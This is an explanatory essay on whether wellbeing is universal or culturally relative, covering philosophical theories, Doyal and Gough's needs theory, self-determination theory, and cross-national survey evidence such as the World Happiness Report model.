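# Universalism and cultural relativism about what makes lives go well

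## What it means to ask whether wellbeing is the same everywhere

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Universalists hold that what makes a life go well is fundamentally the same for everyone, while cultural relativists hold that it depends on the person's culture. Related arguments about morality go back to the ancient Greeks, and the anthropologist Franz Boas and his students gave them an influential modern form in the early twentieth century (*Moral Relativism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). The question about wellbeing became practical when governments began to measure their citizens' wellbeing. By 2023, close to 90 per cent of the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, collected figures on life satisfaction, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). People now also ask AI systems how to live,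 and the developers of those systems have to settle, deliberately or by default, what the advice should promote.

Wellbeing in this sense is narrower than goodness in general. *Well-Being*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a donation to charity. The donation may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question.

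### Four questions

Suppose an engineer turns down a better-paid job abroad to live near her ageing parents. Her old professor thinks she has made her life worse, because achievement is a large part of a good life and she has given up much of it. Her brother cares less about achievement, but he expects that looking after their parents every day will leave her tired and lonely. A neighbour says that in this town a good daughter stays, and that people admire the life she has chosen. The recruiter doubts that she had to choose, since she could have looked after her parents from abroad by paying a nurse, calling every evening and flying home often.

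These people are answering different questions. The professor is talking about the components of wellbeing, meaning what a good life consists of, and the brother is talking about its causes. The neighbour reports what people want or idealize, and the report could be accurate even if the admired life is bad for the woman who lives it. The recruiter is talking about how people express or achieve a good whose value everyone in the conversation might accept.

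Two cultures can agree that something matters to wellbeing but disagree about whether it is a cause of wellbeing or a part of it. Most researchers treat the natural environment as a cause, as the OECD (2025) notes in an annex to its guidelines on measurement. Many Indigenous traditions do not make this distinction. In the Andean principle of *sumaq kawsay*, or *buen vivir* in Spanish, harmony with nature is part of living well. A visiting hydrologist and a village elder could therefore agree that poisoning a river ruins the lives along it, but disagree about whether the river was a cause of those good lives or a part of them. Their answers affect whether something else that produces the same health and enjoyment could fully make up for the loss of the river, which is possible only if the river was just a cause.

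The same conditions can affect wellbeing in different cultures, but custom changes how much they matter. Lomas (2015), in *Positive cross-cultural psychology*, reports that homeless people in Calcutta and in California have comparably low life satisfaction. Close relationships also matter across cultures, but Lomas adds that being unmarried brings greater social disadvantages where marriage is the norm.

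An office worker in Osaka and one in Ohio may both want their colleagues to treat them with respect, and may both suffer when colleagues fail to, but the way people express respect varies. Calling a colleague by first name is rude in Japan and ordinary in the United States. The encyclopedia article *Relativism* uses this example to show why most people are, and should be, relativists about etiquette. Ideals vary as well. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness*, people in some cultures tend to pursue a balance of positive and negative experiences over the greatest possible happiness. This doesn't settle whether a balanced life is also better for the people who prize it.

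### Universalism and relativism about each

Because the questions are separable, each has its own universalist and relativist answer.

| Question | Universalist answer | Relativist answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does wellbeing consist in? | The same components make up a good life for everyone. | The components differ, because each culture's own standards settle what counts as one. |
| What causes it? | The same conditions raise or lower wellbeing everywhere. | Conditions that raise it in one culture have no effect, or the opposite effect, in another. |
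| What do people want or idealize? | People everywhere picture the best life in much the same way. | Cultures hold different pictures of the best life. |
| How do people express or achieve it? | The same practices serve the same goods everywhere. | A practice that serves a good in one culture fails to serve it in another. |

The examples of etiquette show why hardly anyone is a universalist about practices. The philosophical dispute is about the components of wellbeing, and "universalism" and "cultural relativism" refer to positions in that dispute unless qualified. Psychologists often use the words differently. Most of the research that Lomas calls "universalising" is about causes of wellbeing, such as income, work and health, whose effects researchers find in many countries. *Well-being and culture*, a review of the psychological literature, distinguishes the components of wellbeing from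 its determinants and holds that neither is necessarily universal. Few scholars take an extreme position on any of these questions. Lomas places most of the research between the extremes, with the view that people share needs, which culture then shapes. One version of this view is that cultures share the components of wellbeing but give them different weights.

Cultures can have different ideals of the good life even if the same things make life go well in all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a parallel distinction in ethics. Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply about morality. Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. The descriptive claim could be true even if one side of every disagreement was mistaken. People can also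 be mistaken about what is good for them, so a relativist about the components of wellbeing needs an argument as well as evidence that cultures disagree.

The relativist also has to say whose standards count. Critics of the older anthropology complain that it treated cultures as separate and uniform, when in fact they overlap, change and contain many dissenters. The engineer's brother and her neighbour, for example, live in the same town but see her choice differently.

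### One standard, different verdicts

A universalist can accept a great deal of variation. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1978) gives the example of Jack, who ought to drive on the left in England, and Mary, who ought to drive on the right in France. Harman denies that this amounts to relativism, because a single principle requires both drivers to keep to the side designated by law and custom. T. M. Scanlon calls such a view "parametric universalism". The same standard applies everywhere, but its verdicts vary with local circumstances.

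The same can happen with wellbeing. Living near her parents may be good for the engineer and do nothing for a colleague who grew up elsewhere. This difference is consistent with universalism if the explanation is that everyone does better with a few close, dependable ties, and the engineer's are with her parents while the colleague's are with old friends.

Harman gives a formal test for relativism about moral demands. Rewritten for wellbeing, it requires two people, A and B, and some good G such that:

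1. G is a component of A's wellbeing.
2. G is not a component of B's wellbeing.
3. B is someone whose life can go well or badly.
4. No more basic standard applies to both A and B and accounts for (1) and (2), given the differences in their situations.

Parametric universalists can accept the first three conditions. They reject the fourth.

Harman also sets out an obvious objection to relativism of this kind. The fact that G is good for A and not for B can hardly be arbitrary, so something about A must explain it. But then a general principle seems to link that feature to G, and the principle seems to apply to B as well, so condition (4) fails. The slogan "what is good for people is whatever their culture prizes" faces this same objection, since it seems to be a single universal standard that takes culture as an input. Harman thinks that moral relativism survives the objection and is both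 coherent and true.

Cultural relativism about wellbeing, in the sense that matters here, is the view that a culture's approval itself makes things good for its members. Universalism holds that approval counts only because it affects something else, such as how much people enjoy their lives or how their neighbours treat them. The two views disagree when a culture prizes something that leaves its members in pain, in poor health and wishing for another life. On the relativist view, it may still be good for them.

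To find a real difference in standards, we have to hold the other facts fixed and see whether any disagreement remains. Much of it may disappear. David Wong's *Moral relativism* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the argument that societies often share values but act on them differently because their conditions differ. It also gives the relativist's reply that this explains some moral disagreements but not others, such as those over eating animals or the status of the foetus.

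### Three accounts of what is good for a person

Philosophers usually sort theories of what wellbeing consists in into three families, following a scheme Derek Parfit set out in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well-Being* quotes this scheme and then criticises it.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On their account, the engineer chose well if staying gives her a more pleasant life than leaving would have, counting all her feelings, including homesickness and boredom. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any experience she liked, such as that of writing a great novel, while she did nothing. Many people would refuse to plug in, and conclude that something besides experience matters to them.

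Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, and some related theories use her values instead of her desires. On the desire view, the engineer chose well if a life near her parents is what she wants most for her life as a whole. But people can want things out of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age and is offered work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery. He chooses to stay because he has no idea what the alternatives are like. Theorists respond by counting only the desires that a person would keep if fully informed.

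Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people, and not merely because people enjoy or want them. On this view, the engineer's choice depends on how much of each good her two possible lives contain. Critics call such lists elitist because they imply that something can benefit a person who neither enjoys nor wants it. Some philosophers partly accept this objection and propose a hybrid theory, on which the items on the list benefit only people who enjoy or want them.

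A theory of wellbeing has to say which things are good for people and why. A hedonist and a desire theorist may both count pleasant experiences as good, the hedonist because they are pleasant and the desire theorist because people want them. The reason matters for the dispute about culture because desire theorists expect the good life to look very different in different places, since people want different things, but they apply one principle to everybody. That principle is about each person's desires, not their culture's, so if one of two sisters raised in the same house longs to leave, the theory implies that leaving is better for her, even if the other wants to stay.

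Philosophers usually offer all three families as accounts for everyone. The view that a single account fits every being whose life can go well or badly is usually called "invariabilism", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the most common position. Some philosophers instead propose one theory for adults and another for children, or one for humans and another for other animals. The encyclopedia gives examples of theories that differ by age, species and disability, but none that differ by culture.

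### What surveys ask

Researchers who compare countries mostly measure subjective wellbeing, which covers people's pleasant and unpleasant feelings as well as how they evaluate their own lives. The OECD's definition also includes a sense of meaning. These researchers mostly ask four kinds of question.

To measure life satisfaction, interviewers ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", and respondents answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The wording comes from the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), which recommends this question if a survey has room for only one. In a similar question, the Cantril ladder, respondents imagine a ladder with steps numbered 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom the worst, and say which step they stand on.

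Questions about feelings cover a short period, usually the day before. Respondents report how much of that day they felt happy, worried, calm or sad. Any one person's day may have been unusual, so the OECD advises against using this set of questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people.

Meaning is harder to define. The standard question is how far people feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile", and the OECD warns translators not to turn it into a question about whether life is worth living. Researchers often classify meaning under "eudaimonia", Aristotle's word for a flourishing life, but they agree on little else about the category. *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* (Martela and Ryan, 2023) cites a count of at least 45 ways of conceptualizing it. Martela and Ryan would separate a sense of purpose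 from good psychological functioning, and measure the latter through the basic needs in self-determination theory, a theory of motivation.

None of these questions settles what wellbeing consists in. A hedonist will look first at the answers about feelings. Life satisfaction is closer to desire theories, because respondents judge their lives by whatever standard they bring. The OECD treats subjective wellbeing as one part of a broader wellbeing that also includes income, health, safety and social connections. This is in effect an objective list on which people's own verdicts are one item. So when researchers find that health is correlated with life satisfaction in many countries, they have evidence about what causes satisfaction. This is evidence about the components of a good life only if we also assume that a good life consists in satisfaction.

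### One questionnaire everywhere, or measures built from local concepts

Anyone comparing wellbeing across cultures has to choose where the questions come from. They can write a questionnaire in one place, translate it and impose it everywhere, which lets statisticians compare the results across places and over time. Or they can start from the words and concerns of a particular community and build the questions with its members.

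A questionnaire imposed on a community can miss what its people care about. According to the OECD annex, indicators that reflect Western values, such as individual achievement, can mislead in other communities because they leave out communal relationships, ties to land and spirituality. In *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being*, Smith and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and found four recurring aspects of wellbeing that current surveys measure poorly: calm and other quiet positive feelings, feelings directed at other people, social wellbeing and relational wellbeing.

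People may understand a survey question about wellbeing differently from how it was intended. The polling company Gallup tested the item "In general, how often are the various aspects of your life in balance?" in several countries. About half of the people interviewed took it to mean having enough time for the things that matter most to them. Others thought of a balance between good and bad events. A Japanese respondent understood balance as an absence of bias, and some people in Lebanon answered with the strikes and unrest in their country in mind.

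Local measures avoid much of this, but building them takes long consultation, often with people who have good reason to distrust researchers, and the results may not be comparable with those from other communities. The OECD's *Cross-cutting experimental module and question banks* (2025) therefore treats surveys made for one community as a complement to international ones. Six of its trial questions, on feelings such as envy, compassion and forgiveness, come from one such survey, Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Survey.

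The choice of method does not commit anyone to a view about wellbeing itself. A universalist may build measures locally to find out what people share, and a relativist may use a common questionnaire to show where they differ. One question written for a local survey has since been adapted for wider use. New Zealand's statisticians wrote it for Te Kupenga, a survey of Māori wellbeing, to ask how a person's *whānau* was doing, a word that means roughly "family" but includes more. They then asked the whole population a version about "family", letting respondents decide who belonged to theirs, and in 2025 the OECD added it to its experimental questions for use in any country. In New Zealand, the answers correlate closely with life satisfaction, but people's own health and material circumstances matter less to how they rate their family than to how they rate their own lives. When researchers in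 the United States had people choose between aspects of wellbeing, the wellbeing of their family ranked among the most important.

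## The universalist case from basic human needs

If people in different cultures want different lives, universalists need a reason to think that the same things are good for all of them. Many appeal to human needs, arguing that lacking some things harms anyone, including people who neither want nor value them.

### Needs and wants

Need theorists use the word "need" more strictly than people do in everyday speech, where it often means little more than "want", as when someone says they need a new phone. Eighteenth-century sailors got scurvy on long voyages because their food lacked vitamin C. None of them wanted vitamin C, since nobody knew it existed, but going without it made their gums bleed and killed many. People can also want things that do them no good. Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020) point out that buying something does not necessarily make people better off, even if they wanted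 it very much.

The argument from needs to universalism has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If lacking something harms every human being, whether or not they want it, then having it matters to how well anyone's life goes.
2. Some things are like this.
3. So some things matter to how well anyone's life goes, whatever that person or their culture values.

Showing that cultures value different things does not contradict either premise. To refute the claim that something is a basic need, a relativist would have to find people who lack it and are not harmed.

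A relativist can still ask what counts as harm. A monk who has given up marriage and property has lost a great deal by his merchant brother's standards, but nothing by his own. If universalists measure harm by the merchant's ideal of a good life, they assume what they set out to prove.

### Health and autonomy as conditions of any way of life

In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), the philosopher Len Doyal and the political economist Ian Gough define harm without choosing between such ideals. They hold that something seriously harms people if it stops them from pursuing their own goals and taking part in their society. The monk and the merchant have different goals, but neither can pursue them if he is bedridden or too confused to plan his day. Doyal and Gough conclude that everyone has two basic needs, physical health and autonomy of agency.

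Autonomy of agency is the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. It depends on a person's mental health, how well she understands herself and her culture, and whether she has opportunities to do things that matter. A nun who chose her vows and can explain them has this autonomy. A man whose depression keeps him from starting anything has lost much of it, whatever people in his culture think of depression.

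Doyal and Gough then ask what people everywhere require in order to be healthy and autonomous. They call these things intermediate needs, and list eleven:

- nutritious food and clean water
- protective housing
- a safe workplace
- a safe physical environment
- health care
- security in childhood
- significant close relationships
- physical security
- economic security
- safe birth control and childbearing
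- basic education

Doyal and Gough put something on their list only if it contributes to health or autonomy in every culture. They leave out sexual relationships, for example, because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them.

The goods and practices that meet these needs are called "satisfiers", and they vary from place to place. A felt tent on the Mongolian steppe and a brick terrace in Leeds both keep a family warm and dry. The many kinds of dwelling that anthropologists describe are different satisfiers of the same need.

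Critics would find it hard to dismiss Doyal and Gough's basic level of autonomy as a Western ideal presented as neutral, because even someone who wants only to obey her elders must understand what they ask and be able to do it. But Doyal and Gough also describe a higher level, critical autonomy, which is the ability to question the rules of one's own culture and work to change them. It is much less obvious that people harm themselves by never questioning those rules.

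The theory is also limited by how it defines harm. Health and autonomy matter in it because people cannot pursue their goals without them, so it describes what a good life requires but not what it consists of. The same is true of some versions of the capabilities approach, which is about what people are able to do and be. A relativist can accept all eleven intermediate needs and still hold that each culture's standards determine which lives are good, since people have to be alive and able to act to live up to any standards.

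### Self-determination theory

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, makes the stronger claim that certain experiences are themselves essential to psychological health, as nutrients are to the body. Of the theory's three needs, Martela and Ryan define autonomy as the feeling that one's actions are willing and self-endorsed, competence as the feeling of being effective in what one does, and relatedness as the feeling of being connected to, and cared for by, people who matter.

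Deci and Ryan treat autonomy as a feeling about one's actions, whereas Doyal and Gough treat it as an ability. For Deci and Ryan, the engineer who stayed near her parents acted autonomously if she wanted to look after them, even if doing so leaves her with less freedom, but not if her family shamed her into staying. Critics who doubt that autonomy matters outside the West often mean independence, which Deci and Ryan treat as separate.

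Psychologists in the early twentieth century drew up long lists of needs. To keep theirs short, Martela and Ryan set out five criteria that a candidate has to meet:

1. Satisfying the need directly makes people feel better.
2. Frustrating it directly makes people feel worse.
3. Satisfying it over a long period helps people function well, for example in their mental health or their work.
4. It explains why many activities and conditions are good for people. Better public transport may raise older people's wellbeing, for instance, because it gives them more autonomy.
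5. All of this holds in every culture and at every age, with roughly equal effects.

*Basic Psychological Needs Theory*, a chapter in a 2023 handbook, lists nine criteria for a basic psychological need, including that it must be inherent and distinct from the other needs. Martela and Ryan use such criteria to exclude meaning in life, because research suggests that it mostly results from good feelings and satisfied needs. They would consider adding other needs, such as safety and beneficence (the sense of doing good for other people).

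The fifth criterion makes universality part of the definition of a need. Whether anything meets that criterion is an open question, so the theory is not true by definition. If competence turned out to make no difference to people in Peru, the theorists would have to take it off their list.

They do allow for a good deal of variation. Their motto is "universality without uniformity", which *Need-support facilitates well-being across cultural, economic, and political contexts* (King, Haw and Wang, 2024) places between absolutism and relativism. An absolutist expects a need to have the same effect everywhere, and a relativist expects its effects to differ greatly between cultures. On the middle view, a need matters everywhere, but how much it matters may vary. *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues,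 2014) adds that cultures may emphasize different needs and give people different opportunities to satisfy them, and that people may satisfy them by different means. For example, a student in a collectivist society may feel autonomous when she follows the advice of people who are important to her, while a student in an individualist society may feel autonomous when he makes up his own mind.

### Does it matter whether people want what they need?

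If needs are products of culture, people should benefit from satisfying a need mainly when they value it. If needs are universal, people who don't value them should benefit too. Chen and colleagues tested these predictions against each other in two studies.

The participants in the first study were 685 late adolescents, who were either Chinese high school students or Belgian first-year psychology students. They rated nine statements about their lives, such as "I feel I can successfully complete difficult tasks", and then rated how important each of those things was to them. Chen and colleagues compared these answers with a measure of wellbeing that combined self-esteem and symptoms of depression. Students who reported more autonomy and competence had higher wellbeing, with standardized coefficients of 0.36 and 0.41. A coefficient of 0.36 means that two students who differ by one standard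 deviation in autonomy, but are alike in the other respects measured, differ on average by 0.36 of a standard deviation in wellbeing. Relatedness had no detectable link to wellbeing once the model included the other two needs.

The results were similar in both countries, and how much students valued a need made no detectable difference to how strongly it was linked to wellbeing. However, few of these students can have been indifferent to their needs, since the national averages for importance ranged from 3.93 to 4.68 on a five-point scale. Answers to the three statements about autonomy were also not very consistent with each other in China. Their reliability was 0.47, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

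For the second study, Chen and colleagues recruited 1,051 university students in the American Midwest, Beijing, Lima and the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They wrote a new questionnaire and removed statements that did not work the same way in all four countries, such as "I feel free to do things my own way", which they thought might in Chinese suggest independence more than willingness. Many earlier comparisons of countries, including a well-known one by Tay and Diener (2011), had not checked for such problems. Chen and colleagues used half the students to build the questionnaire and the other 526 to test the theory.

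Autonomy and relatedness were each linked to life satisfaction, with coefficients of 0.42 and 0.23, but competence was not. All three needs were linked to vitality, a feeling of being alive and energetic. Students whose needs were more frustrated had more symptoms of depression. These links remained after the researchers allowed for family income and students' satisfaction with their health and finances. Again, they found no significant differences between countries.

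This time they asked students how much they would like certain changes in their lives, such as becoming better at an activity that mattered to them. The links between needs and wellbeing were about as strong for students who didn't much want these changes as for those who wanted them a lot. Need theorists predict this result, but students may say they want little change because they already have what they need. Students with more autonomy tended to want a smaller increase in it, and the Beijing students, who reported the least autonomy, wanted the largest increase. So the study provides little evidence about people who have hardly any autonomy and do not mind.

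A better test is whether people who say they can do without a need still benefit when it is met. Psychologists describe adults who avoid closeness and crave independence as having a "dismissive avoidant" attachment style. These adults may call close relationships unnecessary, but Chen and colleagues cite research by Carvallo and Gabriel (2006) showing that they too benefit from connection with others.

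Studies that measure people's motives indirectly, without asking what they value, have had more mixed results. Sheldon and Schüler (2011) found that people with a strong motive for achievement or for friendly contact gained more from satisfying the corresponding need in particular activities, such as a sports course, but found no such difference for general wellbeing. According to Chen and colleagues, people with weak motives in studies like this still benefited, but less.

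### Larger samples

All of Chen and colleagues' participants were students, and the main tests in the second study used fewer than 150 people per country. With groups this small, a study can easily miss real differences between countries.

Church, Katigbak and colleagues, in *Need Satisfaction and Well-Being* (2013), tested the theory in eight cultures. People who felt their needs were satisfied had higher overall wellbeing, to a similar degree in every culture. In most of the cultures, this held after the researchers allowed for the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion and neuroticism. That helps to answer the objection that cheerful people simply rate everything highly. People who had satisfied some needs much more than others had slightly lower wellbeing, which fits the theorists' claim that satisfying one need well cannot fully make up for a shortage of another.

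In *Needs and Well-Being Across Europe*, Martela, Lehmus-Sun and colleagues (2022) studied the general population, not only students. They analysed answers from 48,550 people in 27 countries, taken from the European Social Survey, which interviewed random samples of people aged 15 and over in 2012 and 2013. They combined nine questions about autonomy, competence and relatedness into one score and compared it with other possible influences on wellbeing. The table gives the average standardized coefficients across Europe.

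| Outcome | Need satisfaction | Household income | Perceived place in society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Meaning in life | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Symptoms of depression | −0.68 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Need satisfaction was associated with higher wellbeing and fewer symptoms of depression in each of the 27 countries. The links varied in strength. A statistical model that made them equal in every country fitted the data much worse than one that let them differ, although Martela and colleagues judge the differences to be small in practice. In this respect, their results favour "universality without uniformity" over the absolutist view, which Chen and colleagues could not rule out with their smaller samples.

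Richer people were also happier, and need satisfaction statistically accounted for 83 per cent of that link. This is relevant to the fourth criterion, that a need should explain why other things are good for people. But the survey measured income, needs and happiness at the same time, so it cannot show that money makes people happier by satisfying their needs.

### Do the questions measure different things?

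The coefficient of 0.86 for happiness is so high that the needs questions and the happiness questions may partly measure the same thing. The overlap is easier to see for meaning. The survey's competence question was whether people felt accomplishment from what they did, and its meaning question was whether they felt that what they did was valuable and worthwhile. Most people who say yes to one will say yes to the other, whether or not competence makes life more meaningful. When Martela and colleagues entered the three needs separately, only competence predicted more meaning, though the model fitted poorly and they advise caution about it. Overlapping questions could explain this result. Chen and colleagues' questionnaire has a similar problem. Agreeing with "I feel like a failure because of the mistakes I make" counts as a sign of frustrated competence, but many depressed people would agree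 because they are depressed.

Need theorists reply that need satisfaction is distinct from subjective wellbeing, a distinction Martela and Sheldon (2019) draw. A surgeon can feel competent and loved while being dissatisfied with her life, though a questionnaire may still fail to separate the two. Martela and Sheldon also place need satisfaction at the core of wellbeing itself. If they are right, the correlations are between one part of wellbeing and another, but correlations alone cannot show that competence is a part of wellbeing. To show that, need theorists would have to argue, as objective list theorists do, that competence is good for people in itself.

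Wellbeing may also affect how well people's needs are met. A happy person may find it easier to make friends and may feel more capable at work, and Martela and colleagues accept that their data cannot rule this out. Martela and Ryan point to experiments, diary studies and studies that follow people over time for evidence of what causes what. In one of these, which Chen and colleagues cite, people whose needs were more frustrated developed more symptoms of bulimia over six months.

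Most of this research also has the same people report both their needs and their wellbeing. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will choose them for both, and this alone can produce a correlation. Chen and colleagues mention one study that avoided the problem by linking frustrated needs to a physiological marker of distress.

In a much larger study, King and colleagues analysed data on 535,512 fifteen-year-olds in 70 countries from PISA, the OECD's international assessment of school students. The students said how much their language teachers listened to their views, made them feel confident, and understood them. These questions are about whether teachers support students' needs, so the study is an indirect test of whether satisfying those needs improves wellbeing. King and colleagues compared the answers with students' reports of their wellbeing and with their scores on a reading test,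 which did not depend on self-report.

They divided the countries into eight cultural groups and specified that links differing greatly in direction and size would count in favour of relativism. They found links in the same direction almost everywhere. The coefficients for life satisfaction ranged from 0.14 to 0.23, although the lowest, for Eastern Europe, was not statistically significant. The links with reading scores were much weaker, from zero in East-Central Europe to 0.12 in Southeast Asia. This may be because self-report inflates the other figures, or because reading scores are a poor measure of wellbeing, since students who read better were slightly less satisfied with their lives and found less meaning in them.

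King and colleagues also found that the link between psychological needs and life satisfaction was nearly as strong in lower-middle-income countries (0.15) as in high-income ones (0.17). This is some evidence against the idea that psychological needs matter only to people who already have enough food and shelter, though the sample contained no low-income countries. The link was also about as strong under authoritarian governments as in full democracies. Political systems may still affect how much autonomy people have. Waterschoot and Ryan (2026) study this using three cross-national surveys in *The impact of democracy on people's well-being through enhanced autonomy*.

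Martela and Ryan hold that the evidence for universality should extend "from modern metropolises to hunter-gatherer societies". Samples of schoolchildren, university students and European households leave out much of that range.

### What would count as a counterexample?

Because people can meet the same need in different ways, a universalist can explain away almost any exception. Suppose the members of a religious order obey their superior in everything and flourish. A critic might cite them as people who do well without autonomy. The need theorist can reply that they obey willingly and so have autonomy. If they had been miserable, the theorist could have said that obedience was frustrating their need for autonomy. Since the theory can be adjusted to fit either result, it does not predict anything about the order.

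To avoid this, theorists must determine whether a need is satisfied without looking at how well the person is doing. They could ask the members of the order whether they feel pressured, in words that the members understand as intended, and measure their wellbeing separately. If those who felt pressured did just as well as those who obeyed willingly, and the same happened in similar communities, it would be hard to keep calling autonomy a universal need. Similarly, Doyal and Gough would have to drop childhood security from their list if researchers found a society in which insecure children grew up just as healthy and autonomous as secure ones.

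Chen and colleagues could have found such a result, for example that Chinese students with more autonomy were no better off than those with less. But their choice of questions may have made this less likely. They removed statements about autonomy that worked differently in China, which made the scores easier to compare but may also have removed some of what is distinctive about how Chinese students think about autonomy.

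They were also lenient about failed predictions. Relatedness had no separate link with wellbeing in their first study, and competence had none with life satisfaction in their second, yet both remain on the list. Need theorists can point out that people who satisfy one need usually satisfy the others too, which makes the effect of each hard to isolate. They can also point out that both needs were separately linked to vitality in the second study.

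How much the theory rules out also depends on how strictly we read "universal". Martela and Ryan require roughly equal effects, while King and colleagues require only broadly similar ones. In King and colleagues' data, the link between teachers' support and meaning in life was 0.16 in Latin America and 0.29 in the Confucian countries, which include China. So the same need could matter in both places, but nearly twice as much in one as in the other.

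## The universalist case from surveys of many countries

Much of the evidence for shared psychological needs comes from students and Europeans. Surveys that cover most of the world let universalists check whether the same correlates of wellbeing recur across countries. A correlate is anything, such as income, health or having friends, that tends to go with higher or lower scores on a wellbeing question. If the same correlates turn up in Kenya, Poland and Japan, people's lives probably go well or badly for similar reasons in all three, but universalists need a further argument to show that a good life consists of the same things in each country.

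### Comparing people and comparing countries

Suppose a researcher wants to know how income goes with life satisfaction. She can compare richer and poorer people within Peru, do the same within Poland, and see whether the results agree. Or she can compare countries, and ask whether average life satisfaction is higher where average income is higher. An equation of this form estimates both links at once:

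score = a + w × (person's income − country's average income) + b × (country's average income) + error

The link between income and score is w within countries and b between countries. If only people's own incomes mattered, w and b would be equal. The gap, b − w, is the expected difference in score between two people with the same income when one lives in a country whose average income is one unit higher.

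Several things might make b and w differ. Rich countries tend to have good hospitals and honest officials, which also help their poorer residents, and this makes b larger. But people may judge their incomes against their neighbours', so that a raise for one person does more for her than the same raise for everybody would, which makes b smaller. Differences between countries in religion, language and how people answer questionnaires can also distort b, but they affect w much less because it compares people in the same country.

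Within countries, unemployed people clearly tend to rate their lives lower than others do. But national unemployment has never significantly predicted national average ratings in the model presented in *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), part of the latest World Happiness Report. This may be partly because unemployment affects too few people to change the average much. If being unemployed lowers a person's rating by one point on a scale from 0 to 10, then five more unemployed people in every hundred lower the national average by only 0.05 points.

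### Six needs in 123 countries

Tay and Diener's 2011 study draws on both kinds of comparison. They used the Gallup World Poll, in which interviewers put the same questions to about 1,000 people per country in most years, and analysed answers from more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. They measured six needs:

- food and shelter
- safety
- social support and love
- respect and pride in what one does
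- mastery
- autonomy

They compared these with three outcomes: people's positions on the Cantril ladder, their positive feelings and their negative feelings. Each need was linked to subjective wellbeing. Food and shelter had the strongest link with the ladder, and social support and respect had the strongest links with positive feelings. People who had food and shelter, respect and autonomy had fewer negative feelings. So the ranking of needs depends on the measure. A hedonist would put social support and respect near the top, while someone who trusts people's overall verdicts on their lives would put food and shelter first.

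The links were fairly consistent across the regions of the world, and they remained when Tay and Diener allowed for household income. They also found that meeting one need went with higher wellbeing largely regardless of whether the others were met. The psychologist Abraham Maslow had proposed in 1943 that people pursue needs in order, starting with food and safety. In the University of Illinois' *Researchers look for ingredients of happiness around the world*, Diener says that people can have good relationships even when they lack some of the basics. On this evidence, those relationships make their lives better even while the basic needs are unmet.

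Tay and Diener also found that, among people whose own needs were equally well met, those who lived where other people's needs were met placed themselves higher on the ladder. In terms of the equation, b was larger than w. A well-fed woman in a country where many go hungry tends to rate her life lower than an equally well-fed woman in a country where few do. This may be because hunger leads to crime, or because she worries about her neighbours. It may also be because well-fed countries have other advantages that the survey didn't measure.

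The study is good evidence that the correlates of well-being are shared across countries, but some of the links may look stronger than they are because the questions about needs overlap with those about well-being, as they do in research on self-determination theory. For example, Tay and Diener counted having felt love the day before towards meeting the social need, although love is itself a pleasant feeling.

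### Predicting a country's average

For the World Happiness Report, Helliwell and colleagues try to explain why average ladder scores are so much higher in some countries than in others. In the 2026 edition, these averages range from 1.4 in Afghanistan to 7.8 in Finland. Helliwell and colleagues fitted a model with six predictors to 2,365 national averages from 155 countries, covering 2005 to 2025. The table uses their coefficients to show how large a difference in average ladder score goes with a given difference in each predictor, when the other five stay the same.

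| Predictor | Difference between two countries | Difference in average ladder score |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | Twice as high | +0.21 |
| Healthy life expectancy | 10 years longer | +0.35 |
| Having someone to count on | 10 more people in every 100 | +0.28 |
| Satisfaction with freedom to choose what to do with one's life | 10 more people in every 100 | +0.15 |
| Seeing corruption as widespread | 10 more people in every 100 | −0.07 |
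| Giving to charity, adjusted for GDP | 10 more people in every 100 | +0.03 (not statistically significant) |

Together the six predictors explain about 76 per cent of the variation, where guessing the overall average every time would explain none and predicting every average exactly would explain 100 per cent. They explain only 43 per cent of the variation in positive emotions and 35 per cent in negative ones. National income and healthy life expectancy do not predict positive emotions.

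Four of the predictors come from the same interviews as the ladder scores, so cheerful respondents might have pushed up both. To check, Helliwell and colleagues split each country's respondents at random and used the answers of one half to predict the ladder scores of the other. The coefficients fell by less than 6 per cent. This rules out most of the influence of individual temperament, but not a national habit of giving high or low answers, which both halves of a country would share.

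The model also uses the same coefficients for every country. This single equation fits countries around the world fairly well, but a relativist about causes could still suspect that having someone to count on matters more in Brazil than in Japan. Tay and Diener's comparison of regions is better evidence on that point. Helliwell and colleagues add that causation may run both ways, since happier people tend to live longer and be more trusting.

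### What explains the rest

The model's prediction errors vary by region. Latin American countries average about half a point more than the model predicts, and Costa Rica now ranks fourth in the world. Southeast Asian countries average about 0.3 points less than predicted. East Asian countries also average slightly less, but the difference is not statistically significant.

A universalist can attribute these gaps to circumstances that the model measures badly. Helliwell and colleagues mention the view that Latin America owes its extra half point to its family and social life. The model's only question about relationships is whether people have relatives or friends to count on in trouble, so it doesn't measure how much time they spend together, for example at a weekly family lunch. If that time together would benefit Finns as much as it benefits Latin Americans, the extra half point is consistent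 with universalism.

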